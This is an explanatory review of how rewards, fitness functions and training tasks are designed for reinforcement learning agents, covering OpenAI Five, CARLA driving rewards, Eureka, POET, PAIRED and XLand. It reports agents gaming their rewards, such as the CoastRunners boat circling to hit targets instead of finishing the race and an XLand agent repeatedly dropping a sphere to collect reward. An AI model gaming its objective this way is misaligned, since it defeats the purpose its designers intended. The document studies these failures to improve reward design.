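$$\nabla_\eta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\, G^{\text{life}} \; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \; \nabla_\eta \theta \,\right]$$

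The last factor, $\nabla_\eta \theta$, measures how a small change to the reward function would have changed the policy weights. The other two indicate whether that change in the weights would have raised $G^{\text{life}}$, the task reward over the rest of the agent's life. Calculating the effect exactly would require tracing it through thousands of policy updates, which isn't feasible, so the researchers traced it through a limited number and used a learned estimate for the rest.

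In one test, each lifetime had 200 episodes, and an invisible goal stayed in the same place throughout. The learned reward encouraged the agent to visit new places until it found the goal, then to keep returning there. Standard curiosity bonuses kept encouraging exploration after there was nothing left to find. In another test, two objects swapped values every 250 episodes. A few episodes before each swap, the learned reward began to discourage the agent from choosing the object it currently favoured, so that the agent could switch more quickly.

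To do this, the reward network needs a memory that spans the agent's whole lifetime. The agent can carry information from one episode to the next only through its policy, so part of the reward's apparent improvement comes from a memory that the agent lacks.

### Learned rewards and learned learning rules

Researchers can also search for the learning rule, the procedure by which an agent changes its policy in response to rewards. An ordinary learning algorithm can maximise a discovered reward, but someone who uses a discovered learning rule on a new task still has to supply a reward.

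Zheng and colleagues compared their method with RL², which trains a network with memory to adapt to new tasks. RL² did better on the original tasks, since its agents already knew how to move around at the start of each life. But when they reversed the meanings of the movement actions, RL² did poorly, while the learned reward still worked. The learned reward also worked for agents with extra diagonal moves and for agents that used a different learning algorithm. A reward can specify which places are worth reaching without specifying how to reach them, so it transfers more easily to agents with different actions.

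Recent work has used language models to direct both kinds of search. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) deals with agents that learn by imitating an expert. A network learns to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the expert's, and a formula turns the network's output into a reward. The researchers had a language model combine and modify candidate formulas, and the formulas they found also worked well in settings outside the search. They took the search method from Goldie and colleagues, who had used it to discover learning algorithms.

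Other systems have language models write whole reward functions as code. *READY* (2026) evolves a separate population of reward programs for each task in a given set. *R²E* (2026) searches for rewards on 14 simulated robot tasks and judges the candidates by each task's performance metric or success rate. People supplied both the tasks and the measures of success.

None of these methods has an equivalent of the shaping theorem. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) groups several of them as two-level methods, in which the upper level optimises for the true reward but does not guarantee that the best policy stays the same. Designers have to rely on testing against the true reward, so any flaw in that reward also makes the test less reliable.

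### Who supplies the fitness function?

Search can find a reward function without a person writing it, but somebody still has to write the search's fitness function. Using another search to find that fitness function would require a further measure to judge the results, and so on.

A fitness function is often much easier to write than a reward. A reward has to guide the agent during its life, ideally at every step, while a fitness function only has to rank complete lives after they have ended. Sorg's example is a chess program. "Win as often as possible" is easy to state but gives the agent very little to learn from. A reward for capturing the queen gives it more, but somebody has to decide how much a queen is worth. With a search, the designer can use wins as the fitness function and let the computer find the values of the pieces.

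I find this reply convincing for chess and for foraging, where success is easy to recognise.

Reward search is weaker where success is hard to define. Sorg assumes that designers understand their own preferences, but acknowledges that they often don't. Someone building a self-driving car might penalise crashes and reward arrival, then discover that the car drives on the hard shoulder because nothing in its goals rules that out. Writing the same two conditions into a fitness function wouldn't fix this, because the search would still favour rewards that get the car to its destination without crashing, even if it drives on the hard shoulder.

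Search can also fail when fitness depends on a rare event, such as a win. If no candidate reward ever leads to a win, all the candidates have the same fitness, and the search has no more guidance than an agent that never receives a reward. Evolution overcame this problem through enormous numbers of animals and a very long time. Designers have to pay for simulations, although the cost is easier to justify when many agents can reuse the reward that the search finds.

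*Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (2024) describes a simulated ecosystem that, like Ackley and Littman's, relies on survival instead of an explicit fitness formula. Agents learn during their lives while a simplified evolutionary process changes their rewards. The population gave up a behaviour that was rewarding at first but harmful in the long run, and it adapted to new items in its surroundings without anyone adjusting the rewards. The programmers still decided what could kill or feed an agent, and these choices determined which rewards would survive. Such a world is useful for studying how goals evolve, but a designer who wants the agents to do a particular job has to build a world in which doing that job keeps them alive.

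## How experts write rewards for games, cars and robots, 2013 to 2026

Arthur Samuel had to list features of a checkers position before his program could learn, and Gerald Tesauro still added some by hand to his best backgammon programs. Deep learning removed much of this work. In 2013, Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues combined a deep neural network with Q-learning, and their agents learned to play Atari games from the images on the screen, without hand-picked features. The reward came from each game's score, which the game's programmers had already designed for human players.

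AlphaGo's developers also had little of the reward to write, because a game of Go ends after about 150 moves with a winner and a loser. Most tasks have no ready-made score, and few produce a clear result that soon. Designers have mostly kept writing rewards for these tasks by hand, even when the agent is a neural network with more than a hundred million adjustable numbers.

### OpenAI Five's price list

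In the video game Dota 2, two teams of five each try to destroy a building in the other's base. The rules determine the winner as clearly as in Go, but a game lasts about 45 minutes, during which an agent acts around 20,000 times. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, a team of five agents that beat the world champions 2–0 in April 2019.

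A win is too far away to guide an agent early in the game. Berner and colleagues measure how far ahead an agent looks by its horizon,

$$H = \frac{T}{1-\gamma}$$

where $T$ is the length of a step in seconds. With a horizon of 180 seconds, which they used in many experiments, a win 45 minutes away keeps about three ten-millionths of its value. They therefore added 20 other rewards and penalties to the reward for winning. Here are some of them.

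| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Winning the game | +5 to every hero on the team |
| Destroying an enemy barracks | +6 to every hero on the team |
| Dying | −1 |
| Gaining one unit of gold | +0.006 |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 |
| Spending one second in the wrong part of the map | −0.15 |

Killing an enemy brings gold and experience, which have their own rewards. The designers thought the total was too high, so they penalized the kill itself to reduce it.

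OpenAI's researchers wrote this list at the start of the project from their own knowledge of the game, and made only minor changes afterwards. To keep both teams from gaining at once, they subtracted the opposing team's average reward from each hero's. They shared more of each hero's reward with teammates as training went on. They also shrank every reward except the one for winning by 40% for each ten minutes of play, because heroes grow so powerful that rewards from late in the game would otherwise dominate. Winning is worth as much to a hero as 833 units of gold at the start of a game, and about 3,900 after half an hour.

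Berner and colleagues modelled the list loosely on potential-based shaping, but they acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't apply. For example, a hero keeps its reward for gaining gold even if it later loses the gold. Such a list can outweigh the goal it is meant to serve. *Gym-μRTS* (2021), which presents a simpler strategy game for research, uses weights its designers picked by hand with very little tuning. A win earns +10, a loss −10 and each new combat unit +4. Leaving discounting aside, an agent that loses but builds six more combat units than it would have built in a win earns more total reward.

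OpenAI twice tried training agents on wins and losses alone, first with an earlier bot for one-on-one games. OpenAI (2018) reports that training was about ten times slower and stalled somewhat in the middle. The bot reached a rating of 70, about the level of a semi-professional, compared with 90 for the best bot trained on the full list.

In the second attempt, a small experiment with the five-player game, Berner and colleagues raised the horizon to an hour, so a win 45 minutes away kept about 47% of its value. The agents learned much more slowly than with the full list but reached a rating of 155 on a different scale, where a bot with hand-coded rules scores about 100 and the version that beat the champions scored 254. The hand-written rewards clearly saved a great deal of training, but the experiment was too small to show whether agents could become champions without them.

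Some of the hints may have been unnecessary. For the one-on-one bot, the team had written a special reward for creep blocking, in which a player slows down their own side's minor units. A two-on-two model later learned creep blocking without any such reward. The agents also beat good amateur players despite a bug that heavily penalised heroes for reaching level 25.

OpenAI could tolerate mistakes like this because it independently rated its agents by how often they won, so bad reward values would show up as lost games. Besides writing the reward, people wrote scripts that bought the heroes' items, limited the game to 17 of its 117 heroes and fed the agents about 16,000 numbers describing the state of the game instead of images.

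### A boat that never finished and a car that wouldn't overtake

A ready-made score can also be a bad reward. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, people try to finish ahead of the other boats, but they earn points by hitting targets along the course. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark's *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016) describes an agent that OpenAI trained on that score. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit the same three targets whenever they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire and crashed into other boats, and it didn't finish the race, yet it scored about 20% more than human players on average.

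The score worked well enough for people because they already knew that the point of a race is to finish it, so the game's designers never had to put that into the score. An agent that learns only from the score has no other way to learn that it should finish.

Sony's agent for the racing game Gran Turismo learned to follow other cars instead of overtaking them, so the researchers added a reward for passing. They also penalized the agent for losing ground to an opponent, so it couldn't gain reward by repeatedly dropping back and passing the same car. The resulting agent, GT Sophy, beat some of the world's best Gran Turismo drivers.

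In both games, a person watching the agent could see immediately that it was doing the wrong thing. Bad behaviour is harder to spot when it is rare, or when people disagree about what good behaviour is.

### Eight checks for a driving reward

Driving on public roads has no winner, and it affects passengers, pedestrians, other drivers and whoever maintains the road. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers on driving agents trained by reinforcement learning. They studied ten in detail and wrote to the researchers for information the papers left out. They proposed eight sanity checks that a designer can apply to a reward function without training anything, or after watching what an agent has learned.

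| Check | What to look for | In the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Rewards for how to drive, not for results, without a guarantee that they do no harm | 13 of 19 papers used shaping |
| 2. Wrong preferences | Two drives that people and the reward rank differently | 7 of 9 rewards preferred a crash to staying parked |
| 3. Wrong attitude to risk | A risk that the reward accepts but people wouldn't | All 9 rewards |
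| 4. Loopholes | Bad behaviour in a trained agent that the reward encourages | A racing car that stuck to the middle of the track |
| 5. Missing outcomes | Something people care about that the reward ignores | For example, a jerky ride |
| 6. Double counting | Two terms that measure the same outcome | For example, penalties for both collisions and repair bills |
| 7. Trial and error | Changes to the reward made to help the agent learn | All 8 teams that described their process |
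| 8. Incomplete description | Missing details of the reward, discount factor, step length or ending | 9 of 10 papers |

Knox and colleagues treat a failure on any of the first four checks as a flaw in the reward, and a failure on the others as a warning. For instance, OpenAI's penalty for killing heroes corrects for double counting.

The second check takes only some arithmetic. The developers of CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, trained an agent with the reward

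$$r = \Delta d + \frac{\Delta v}{20} - 2\,(\Delta s + \Delta o) - \frac{\Delta c}{50{,}000}$$

where $d$ is the distance covered towards the goal in metres, $v$ is the speed in km/h and $c$ is the collision damage on a scale from 0 to 1. The letters $s$ and $o$ stand for the shares of the car that are on the pavement and in the opposite lane. The symbol $\Delta$ means the change in each quantity since the last step.

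Knox and colleagues assumed a trip of 1 km at 60 km/h. They compared a car that stays parked with one that drives perfectly for half the trip, then swerves entirely into the opposite lane and is wrecked.

| Drive | Calculation | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Stays parked | 0 | 0 |
| Crashes halfway | 500 + 3 − 0.00002 − 2 | 501 |
| Arrives safely | 1,000 + 3 | 1,003 |

This reward gives a much higher score to a drive that is certain to end in a crash than to leaving the car parked, though nearly everyone would rather leave it parked. The swerve and the collision together subtract about 2 points, as much as two metres of driving adds. Seven of the nine rewards that Knox and colleagues could test this way also gave the crash a higher score.

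The other two rewards failed the third check, which asks how much risk of a crash a reward will accept. One of them was for crossing an intersection. It gave −0.01 per step, −10 for a collision and +1 for getting across, which Knox and colleagues worked out as −10.1 for a crash, −1 for waiting until time ran out and 0.8 for success. Driving and waiting are equally good when the probability of success $p$ satisfies

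$$0.8\,p - 10.1\,(1-p) = -1$$

This gives $p \approx 0.83$. The reward therefore favours driving as long as the car crashes on fewer than about one trip in six.

For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how often drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 crash. None of the nine rewards required driving as safe as that. The strictest would accept about one crash per kilometre, roughly 2,000 times the teenagers' rate. (One of the nine was written for a racing video game, so real-world safety isn't a fair standard for it.)

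These figures don't measure how often the trained cars crashed. They depend on assumptions about speed and distance and leave out discounting, although Knox and colleagues expect other reasonable assumptions to give the same overall picture. The researchers they reviewed also mostly trained their agents in simulators, where a crash does no harm. But a reward like CARLA's will never push an agent to become safe enough for a real road, and many papers hid this problem by reporting other measures of performance instead of the return.

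Designers have a reason to keep the crash penalty low. A beginner crashes constantly, so if the penalty is large, it may correctly learn that never moving is best. Knox and colleagues suggest either starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or keeping the true penalty fixed in the task and training with a lower one that rises as the agent improves. I think they are right to keep the true penalty fixed, because how bad a crash is doesn't depend on how well the agent currently drives.

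Even a simple reward term can be hard to get right. Suppose the reward for progress is the fraction of the route that a car completes. A taxi service that always drops passengers exactly halfway would then score the same as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest. Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second service. They suggest expressing every outcome in money so that the terms can be added without arbitrary weights. There is some precedent for this, since the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million in 2020. Every other outcome, such as frightening a passenger, would still need a price.

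### Tuning by trial and error

In trial-and-error design, somebody writes a reward, trains an agent, looks at the result, changes the reward and trains again. In 2023, Booth, Knox and colleagues reported in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that 92% of 24 expert practitioners surveyed had designed their latest reward this way. They then tested whether this process produces rewards that work only with the algorithm used to tune them.

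Booth and colleagues used the existing hungry-thirsty grid, where an agent must drink before it can eat, and shortened each attempt to 200 steps. A reward function in this grid is four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. They trained Q-learning agents with 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by how many steps the agents spent without hunger during training. Then they changed one setting of the learning algorithm and ranked the functions again.

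They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Changing the discount factor gave values between 0.04 and 0.12, so knowing which rewards worked well with one discount factor was almost no help in predicting which would work with another. One reward function kept agents free of hunger for about 94,000 of 400,000 steps when the discount factor was 0.8, but for only about 13,000 when it was 0.99.

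The discount factor partly defines the task by setting how much later meals count, so changing it should cause some reshuffling. But changing the learning rate, which affects only how quickly the agent adjusts its estimates, gave a value of just 0.11.

The rankings also changed between algorithms. Booth and colleagues tested 107 reward functions with Q-learning and three deep learning algorithms, and found values between −0.08 and 0.25. In the most extreme case, the same reward function led to about 232,000 steps without hunger with one algorithm and 107 with another. When they repeated the comparison with 30 new runs per algorithm, the gap narrowed to averages of about 139,000 and 15,000.

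If researchers tune a reward until their own algorithm works and then use the same reward to test another algorithm, the comparison favors their own. They may report that their algorithm is better when they have only found a reward that suits it.

### What thirty designers did in an hour

Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people, whom they call experts, design rewards for the same grid, though passing a course that covered reinforcement learning in depth was enough to qualify as an expert. The participants were one postdoctoral researcher, 22 graduate students and 7 advanced undergraduates. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings while thinking aloud, and the ten with the best agents would each win $10.

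The experts could all have used the obvious reward, which gives 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise. Any of the algorithms on offer could have learned from it, yet only one person didn't add hints to the reward. The experts tried about four reward functions each on average.

Sixteen of the 30 final reward choices didn't describe the task correctly. Booth and colleagues computed the best policy for each reward and checked whether an agent following it ate as often as one following the best policy for the obvious reward. Most rewards passed when food and water were in adjacent corners, but fewer than half passed when they were in opposite corners.

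Booth and colleagues then looked at 22 people who had tried several rewards and whose final choice worked at least in the easier layouts. They counted 15 of them (68%) as having overfitted, meaning that a reward the person had tried and rejected did better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. The difference had to be at least 20,000 steps without hunger out of a million, which would be fairly easy to find with several rejected rewards and three algorithms to try them on. Some differences were much larger, though. One person replaced a reward that gave about 138,000 steps without hunger with one that gave about 1,000 on the same algorithm.

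The most common mistake was to score each situation by how good it seemed. 83% of the designers did this at some point, and only 30% mentioned that the agent adds rewards up over time. One person reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best and being both was worst, and chose these numbers:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1.0 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1.0 |

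Each number looks reasonable by itself. But suppose the food is nine steps from the water. On a lucky trip, the agent walks nine steps without getting thirsty, eats for ten steps and walks nine steps back, now hungry and thirsty. It earns about

$$9 \times 0.3 + 10 \times 1.0 - 9 \times 1.0 = 3.7$$

over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step. If it stays at the water and keeps drinking, it earns close to 0.3 per step, and still 0.17 if it is thirsty a tenth of the time. The best policy is therefore to drink forever and never eat. A small reward for a mediocre situation can beat a large reward for a good one if the agent can stay in the mediocre situation indefinitely.

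We can't tell from an hour's work on one small puzzle how often professional teams make this mistake on projects that last months. But the puzzle has only four numbers to choose, and the CARLA reward has a similar flaw, because its two-point deduction for a wrecked car doesn't work as a penalty once the points for driving are counted.

Booth and colleagues advise designers to write two versions of the reward, one that states what counts as success and stays fixed, and another that helps the agent learn and that the designer may tune freely. Singh and colleagues made the same separation between a fitness function and the reward an agent learns from, but in Booth and colleagues' approach a person searches for the second reward.

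### Language models that write reward code

If designers mostly try a reward, look at the results and try again, a program might be able to do this for them. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) uses GPT-4, an OpenAI language model that can write code, to do this in a loop.

1. GPT-4 receives a short description of the task and the parts of the simulator's code that define its variables, such as the positions of a robot's fingertips. It writes 16 reward functions in Python.
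2. The system trains an agent with each reward function that runs without errors.
3. A fitness function scores the trained agents.
4. The system takes the best reward function and compiles a report on it, with the value of each part of the reward, and of the fitness function, at several points during training.
5. GPT-4 receives that reward function and its report, and writes 16 new versions.

The loop runs for five rounds, and the whole process restarts five times, so the system may consider up to 400 reward functions for one task. The report is useful because the fitness score shows how well a reward worked but not why. For example, if one part of the reward hardly changes during training, the agent probably isn't learning from it, and GPT-4 can rescale or replace it.

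In an example from Ma and colleagues, a robot hand has to turn an object to a target angle. As printed, GPT-4's first draft of the reward added the distance from the object to the nearest fingertip, so the hand would have earned more by keeping its fingers away. A later version rewarded closeness instead, made the reward for the right angle more sensitive and added a penalty for spinning the object too fast. A human designer might well have made the same changes.

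Ma and colleagues compared GPT-4's rewards with those written by the researchers who had designed the 29 simulated robot tasks. GPT-4's rewards did at least as well on all nine tasks in one collection and on 15 of 20 two-handed tasks in another. Ma and colleagues describe this as outperforming experts on 83% of the tasks, though by their own breakdown that share includes tasks where the two were about equal. Using a sequence of training stages, the system also taught a simulated hand to spin a pen rapidly, which they say nobody had managed before.

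The comparison put GPT-4 at a disadvantage because Ma and colleagues kept algorithm settings that other people had tuned to suit the human rewards. But it also favored GPT-4, because the system chose among its candidates with the same fitness function that decided the final comparison, and few human designers could have tested hundreds of versions that way. Booth's results also suggest that the winning rewards might do less well with a different learning algorithm, since the system tested every candidate with the same one.

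*RF-Agent* (2026) organises its candidate rewards as a tree, in which each new reward branches off an earlier one, and uses tree search to decide which branch to develop next. Eureka carries only the best reward from each round into the next, so it can abandon a promising idea after one poor result. RF-Agent makes better use of earlier attempts, but it still has to train an agent with each candidate reward to test it, and this training takes the most computation.

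In these systems the designer no longer writes the reward signal or spends days adjusting it. People still describe the task, build the simulator, tune the learning algorithm and write the fitness function the system uses to choose among candidate rewards. For the two-handed tasks in Eureka, the fitness function was a simple test of success or failure, such as whether the hands had turned a cup by 180 degrees. Writing such a test is much less work than writing a good reward, because the simulator tracks the cup's angle and the target is unambiguous.

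Nobody has a test like that for driving. If a team used the CARLA reward as its fitness function, the system would keep a reward that led the car to crash after 600 metres and discard one that led it to stay parked. Further rounds of search might raise the score by finding a reward that got the car to 900 metres before it crashed.

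## Tasks and worlds generated by algorithms, 2019 to 2026

Eureka wrote rewards for 29 robot tasks, but people had designed the tasks. Once an agent can do every task it has, more training teaches it very little, because a learning algorithm makes the actions from better attempts more likely, and no attempt is better than another if they all earn full reward. An agent also learns nothing from a task it always fails.

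A computer can generate new tasks at random, but most will be too easy or too hard. Suppose it generates mazes with 1 to 100 junctions, where each junction has two turnings and a wrong turn ends the attempt. An agent that guesses gets through 10 junctions about once in a thousand attempts, so at least nine tenths of the mazes are practically impossible for it. Once the agent has learned to turn the right way 99% of the time, it gets through 10 junctions on 90% of attempts and 100 junctions on 37%, so it has most to learn from the long mazes.

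The useful tasks therefore change as the agent learns. In pole balancing, Selfridge and colleagues changed the task by hand, shortening the track in stages. More recent systems generate tasks and choose among them automatically.

### Obstacle courses that evolve

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) trains a simulated two-legged robot to walk across a landscape without falling over. POET starts with one flat course and one untrained neural network to control the robot, then repeats three steps.

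1. It makes new courses by randomly changing the settings of courses on which the robot already does well. It keeps a new course only if the robot scores between 50 and 300 on it, and gives priority to courses unlike the earlier ones. (A score of 230 counts as success if the robot also reaches the end.) When there are more than 20 courses, it drops the oldest.
2. It trains each network a little further on its own course.
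3. It tries the networks on each other's courses. If a network from elsewhere does better than the current one, a copy takes over.

In one run, the robot on the flat course learned to shuffle along on its knees, which works well enough there. A copy of its network went to a new course with small stumps, where it kept tripping and eventually learned to stand and jump. POET then copied this upright walker back to the flat course. After further training, the upright walker scored 349 there, while the kneeling walker reached 309 with the same amount of computation.

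Wang and colleagues also trained new networks directly on three courses that POET had generated and solved. The best scores from five attempts per course were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. The robots walked up to a difficult obstacle and stopped, because they lost 100 points for falling. A large crash penalty can have the same effect on a driving agent. Gradually raising the difficulty from flat ground to the target course often worked for the easier targets but failed for the harder ones.

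This comparison favours POET, since the targets were all courses it had already solved. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET can't guarantee a solution to a course somebody picks in advance. There is stronger evidence that copying networks between courses helps. When the researchers switched off copying, POET solved none of the courses in the hardest category.

The researchers wrote one reward, mostly for moving forward, and used it on every course. They also defined five settings, such as the width of gaps and the height of stumps, and gave each a maximum. POET can combine these settings in a huge number of ways, but it can't add features outside them, such as doors or slippery floors. *Enhanced POET* (2020), a follow-up, acknowledges that the original struggled to balance creativity with optimisation.

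### A builder rewarded for regret

Somebody had to choose POET's limits of 50 and 300. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) looked for a way to adjust difficulty without such limits. In their method, PAIRED, one network builds mazes on a grid by placing the start, the goal and then the obstacles one at a time. A second network, the learner, tries to reach the goal.

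If the builder's reward is simply the learner's failure, it can do no better than to wall off the goal. PAIRED therefore adds a rival agent that attempts the same mazes, and gives the builder a reward equal to

$$\text{regret} = U(\text{rival}) - U(\text{learner})$$

where $U$ is an agent's return. In decision theory, regret is the gap between what somebody got and the best they could have got. The rival's return serves as an estimate of the best possible one. The builder and the rival learn to increase the regret, and the learner learns to reduce it.

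Suppose an agent that reaches the goal gets a return of 1, minus 0.01 for each step it took, and an agent that never reaches it gets 0.

| Maze | Rival's return | Learner's return | Builder's reward for failure alone | Builder's reward for regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open room: both arrive in 5 steps | 0.95 | 0.95 | −0.95 | 0 |
| Short detour: only the rival arrives, in 10 steps | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
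| Long maze: only the rival arrives, in 40 steps | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A builder rewarded only for the learner's failures gets no more reward for the short detour than for the walled-off goal, and it gets less once the learner has mastered the detour. If the builder is rewarded for regret instead, the walled-off goal earns nothing, and the short detour earns the most because it is the easiest maze that the learner can't yet solve. Once the learner masters the detour, the regret there falls to zero, and the builder gets more reward for the long maze.

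Dennis and colleagues proved that if all three networks reach an equilibrium, the learner's policy has the smallest possible worst-case regret, but this kind of training doesn't always reach one. The rival also has to be good enough, because the builder gets no reward for a solvable maze that neither agent solves.

The researchers tested PAIRED on mazes that a person had designed and the agents had never seen. In the Labyrinth maze, PAIRED's agents reached the goal in 40% of attempts, compared with 10% for agents whose builder was rewarded when they failed and 0% for agents trained on random obstacles. In the maze called Maze, the figures were 18%, 0% and 0%. Random obstacles rarely line up into walls, so agents trained on them get little practice with corridors.

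The developer supplies what Dennis and colleagues call an underspecified environment, which leaves some settings open. For the mazes, the researchers supplied the grid, the movements and the reward for reaching the goal. They add that generating environments may be unnecessary when a designer can easily list all the important cases, as in some games.

### Billions of tasks in XLand

The goal is always to cross the course in POET and to reach a goal square in PAIRED's mazes. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues at DeepMind, 2021) varied the goals too. It used XLand, a simulated 3D world of platforms, ramps and movable objects. A task in XLand combines a landscape, a goal for each player and policies for the other players.

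The goals consist of simple conditions, such as being near something, seeing it or holding it, joined by "and", "or" and "not". In hide and seek, for example, the seeker's goal is to see the hider, and the hider's goal is not to be seen. An attempt lasts 900 steps, and the agent receives a reward of 1 for each step on which its goal is true. Because the goal determines the reward, nobody has to write a reward function for each task.

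Goals combine up to nine of about 200 conditions, which gives more than $10^{18}$ goals and $10^{37}$ two-player games. The goals are less varied than these numbers suggest. Holding a yellow sphere and holding a purple sphere count as different goals, although Stooke and colleagues expect colour to have a negligible effect on difficulty.

To choose training tasks, the system has the agent play each candidate ten times and compares its scores with those of a policy that acts at random. It accepts the task if the random policy does badly and the agent reliably beats it but rarely scores high. The limits for these conditions change during training. The system trains several agents at once, each with its own limits, and replaces weaker agents with altered copies of better ones.

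This requires a definition of "better". Stooke and colleagues wanted broad ability, so they chose a fitness function that favored it. In the later stages, an agent counted as better than another only if it did at least as well on both its weakest tasks and its typical ones. Excellent results in a few games couldn't make up for failure in many others.

In DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), each agent in the last of five generations trained for 200 billion steps on 3.4 million different tasks. The researchers tested the final agent on 11,746 unseen tasks. It earned some reward in every task that a person could have solved, though meeting its goal for one step out of 900 was enough to count. A more demanding test used 42 tasks written by people, including hide and seek and capture the flag. The agent met its goal for an average of 585 steps, which is at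 least 65% of the best possible score.

When Stooke and colleagues trained agents on tasks picked without the filter, performance fell by about 65%. At the start of training, the agents also needed a reward for making a goal true and then false again, which encouraged them to interact with objects. Without the filter or this reward, the agents learned nothing useful.

A generated goal can also fail to capture the purpose of a task. In Stop Rolling, a hand-written task, the agent earns reward while a sphere is neither on the floor at the bottom of a slope nor in the agent's grip. The fourth-generation agent repeatedly lifted and dropped the sphere, earning reward while it fell. The fifth-generation agent threw the sphere up the slope and blocked it with its body, which is much closer to what the task's name suggests.

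### AdA and the size of the task pool

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes AdA, DeepMind's successor to this agent. In the new version of XLand, rules make certain objects disappear when they meet and others appear in their place. Some of the rules are hidden, so the agent has to experiment. It gets several tries at the same task and can remember the earlier ones, but its network's weights don't change after training.

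The new XLand has more than $10^{40}$ possible tasks, and AdA's main training drew on a pool of 25 billion. The system kept an archive of the tasks with the highest estimated regret and trained the agent on those. Unlike PAIRED, it estimated regret from the agent's own prediction errors, without a rival agent. Agents trained this way did much better than agents trained on random tasks.

The researchers compared AdA with people on 30 unseen tasks that other people had written. AdA improved from one try to the next about as quickly as the players did, although the players complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores. Separately, agents trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks did better than agents trained on a pool of 200 million, especially when the network was large. The researchers suspect that large networks can overfit even to 200 million tasks.

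### Agents that choose their own goals

In XLand, a separate program chooses what the agent practises, whereas an autotelic agent chooses for itself. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey, uses the word, from the Greek for "self" and "goal", for agents that generate their own goals and learning signals.

Such an agent picks a goal, tries to reach it and then scores itself with a goal-achievement function, which measures progress towards that goal. Its policy takes the goal as an input, so one network can learn to pursue many goals. The agent can use learning progress to decide what to practise next, as the language model agent in *MAGELLAN* did.

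In *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents*, Teodorescu and Yuan (2022) describe how an agent that sets its own goals can produce a curriculum, moving on to harder goals until it has mastered everything it can achieve. They say that how the agent represents goals is of "paramount importance". For example, if a robot's goals are positions of its hand, it can aim for any point in the room but can't aim to open a drawer. If its goals are sentences, it can aim to open the drawer, but it needs some way to tell whether the drawer is open. Usually a person decides how the agent represents its goals, and so determines which goals it can choose.

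### Subtasks that respect the main reward

An agent with one main task can also set itself smaller ones. In reinforcement learning, an option is a way of behaving together with a rule for when to stop, such as walking to the door and stopping there. An agent that can predict where its options lead can plan in large steps instead of one movement at a time. To learn an option, the agent needs a subtask, and most earlier methods used subtasks that ignored the main reward.

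Suppose an agent loses 1 point for every step and sets itself the subtask of reaching a doorway. The short route takes 5 steps but crosses broken glass, which loses the agent another 10 points. The long route takes 9 steps and avoids the glass. If the subtask is only to find the shortest path, the agent learns the short route and loses 15 points, when the long route would have lost it only 9. When it later makes plans, the short route is the only one it can use to reach the doorway.

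Richard Sutton and his colleagues proposed a remedy in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022). During a subtask, the agent still receives the main reward, plus a bonus that depends on a feature of the state where it stops, such as being in a doorway. With a bonus of 20, the short route is worth 5 and the long one 11, so the agent learns the long one. In their tests, options learned this way were much more likely to be useful for planning than those from several other methods.

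Sutton later made subtasks central to OaK ("options and knowledge"), his design for an agent that learns continually from experience. *The Oak Architecture*, NeurIPS's summary of one of his talks, lists five steps that the agent keeps repeating.

1. It constructs a new feature of its situation.
2. It sets itself the subtask of achieving that feature.
3. It learns an option that does so.
4. It learns a model of where the option leads.
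5. It plans with that model.

In principle, the agent never runs out of subtasks, because solving old ones can help it construct new features. In a lecture reported by The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, Sutton argued that the world is too big for designers to build in all the concepts an agent will need, so the agent has to find them while it is running.

So far, OaK is an outline of how superintelligence could arise, not a finished system with results. People would no longer need to supply intermediate tasks, but the agent would still need a main reward. If every subtask respects that reward, a mistake in the reward will affect every subtask.

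### Asking a language model what is interesting

Filtering tasks by difficulty or learning progress removes the impossible and the already mastered ones, but it can still leave an endless supply of pointless ones. For example, an agent that can put two cups on a table can probably learn to do it with three, then four, and so on. It makes a little progress each time, but few people would want it to spend its training this way.

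*OMNI* (2023) deals with this by using a large model trained on human-generated data to pick the interesting tasks from the learnable ones. The paper argues that interest is hard to define but that such a model has learned people's sense of it. In the paper's tests, agents trained on the chosen tasks did better than agents trained on random tasks or on tasks picked by learning progress alone. *OMNI-EPIC* (2024) extends the approach to environments written in code, which can describe a much wider range of worlds than a handful of settings for gaps and stumps.

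Lenat's rules of thumb in AM had the same purpose, but he wrote them for sets. A language model covers far more subjects without anyone having to write rules, though its standard for what is interesting still comes from human writing. That standard may be least reliable for tasks unlike anything people have written about, and an endless search should eventually reach such tasks.

### What people still define

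These methods cut the work per task to almost nothing. Nobody could have written AdA's 25 billion tasks by hand, or a separate reward for each. Instead, the team built the simulator, the language for goals and the rules for choosing tasks, which they had to do only once.

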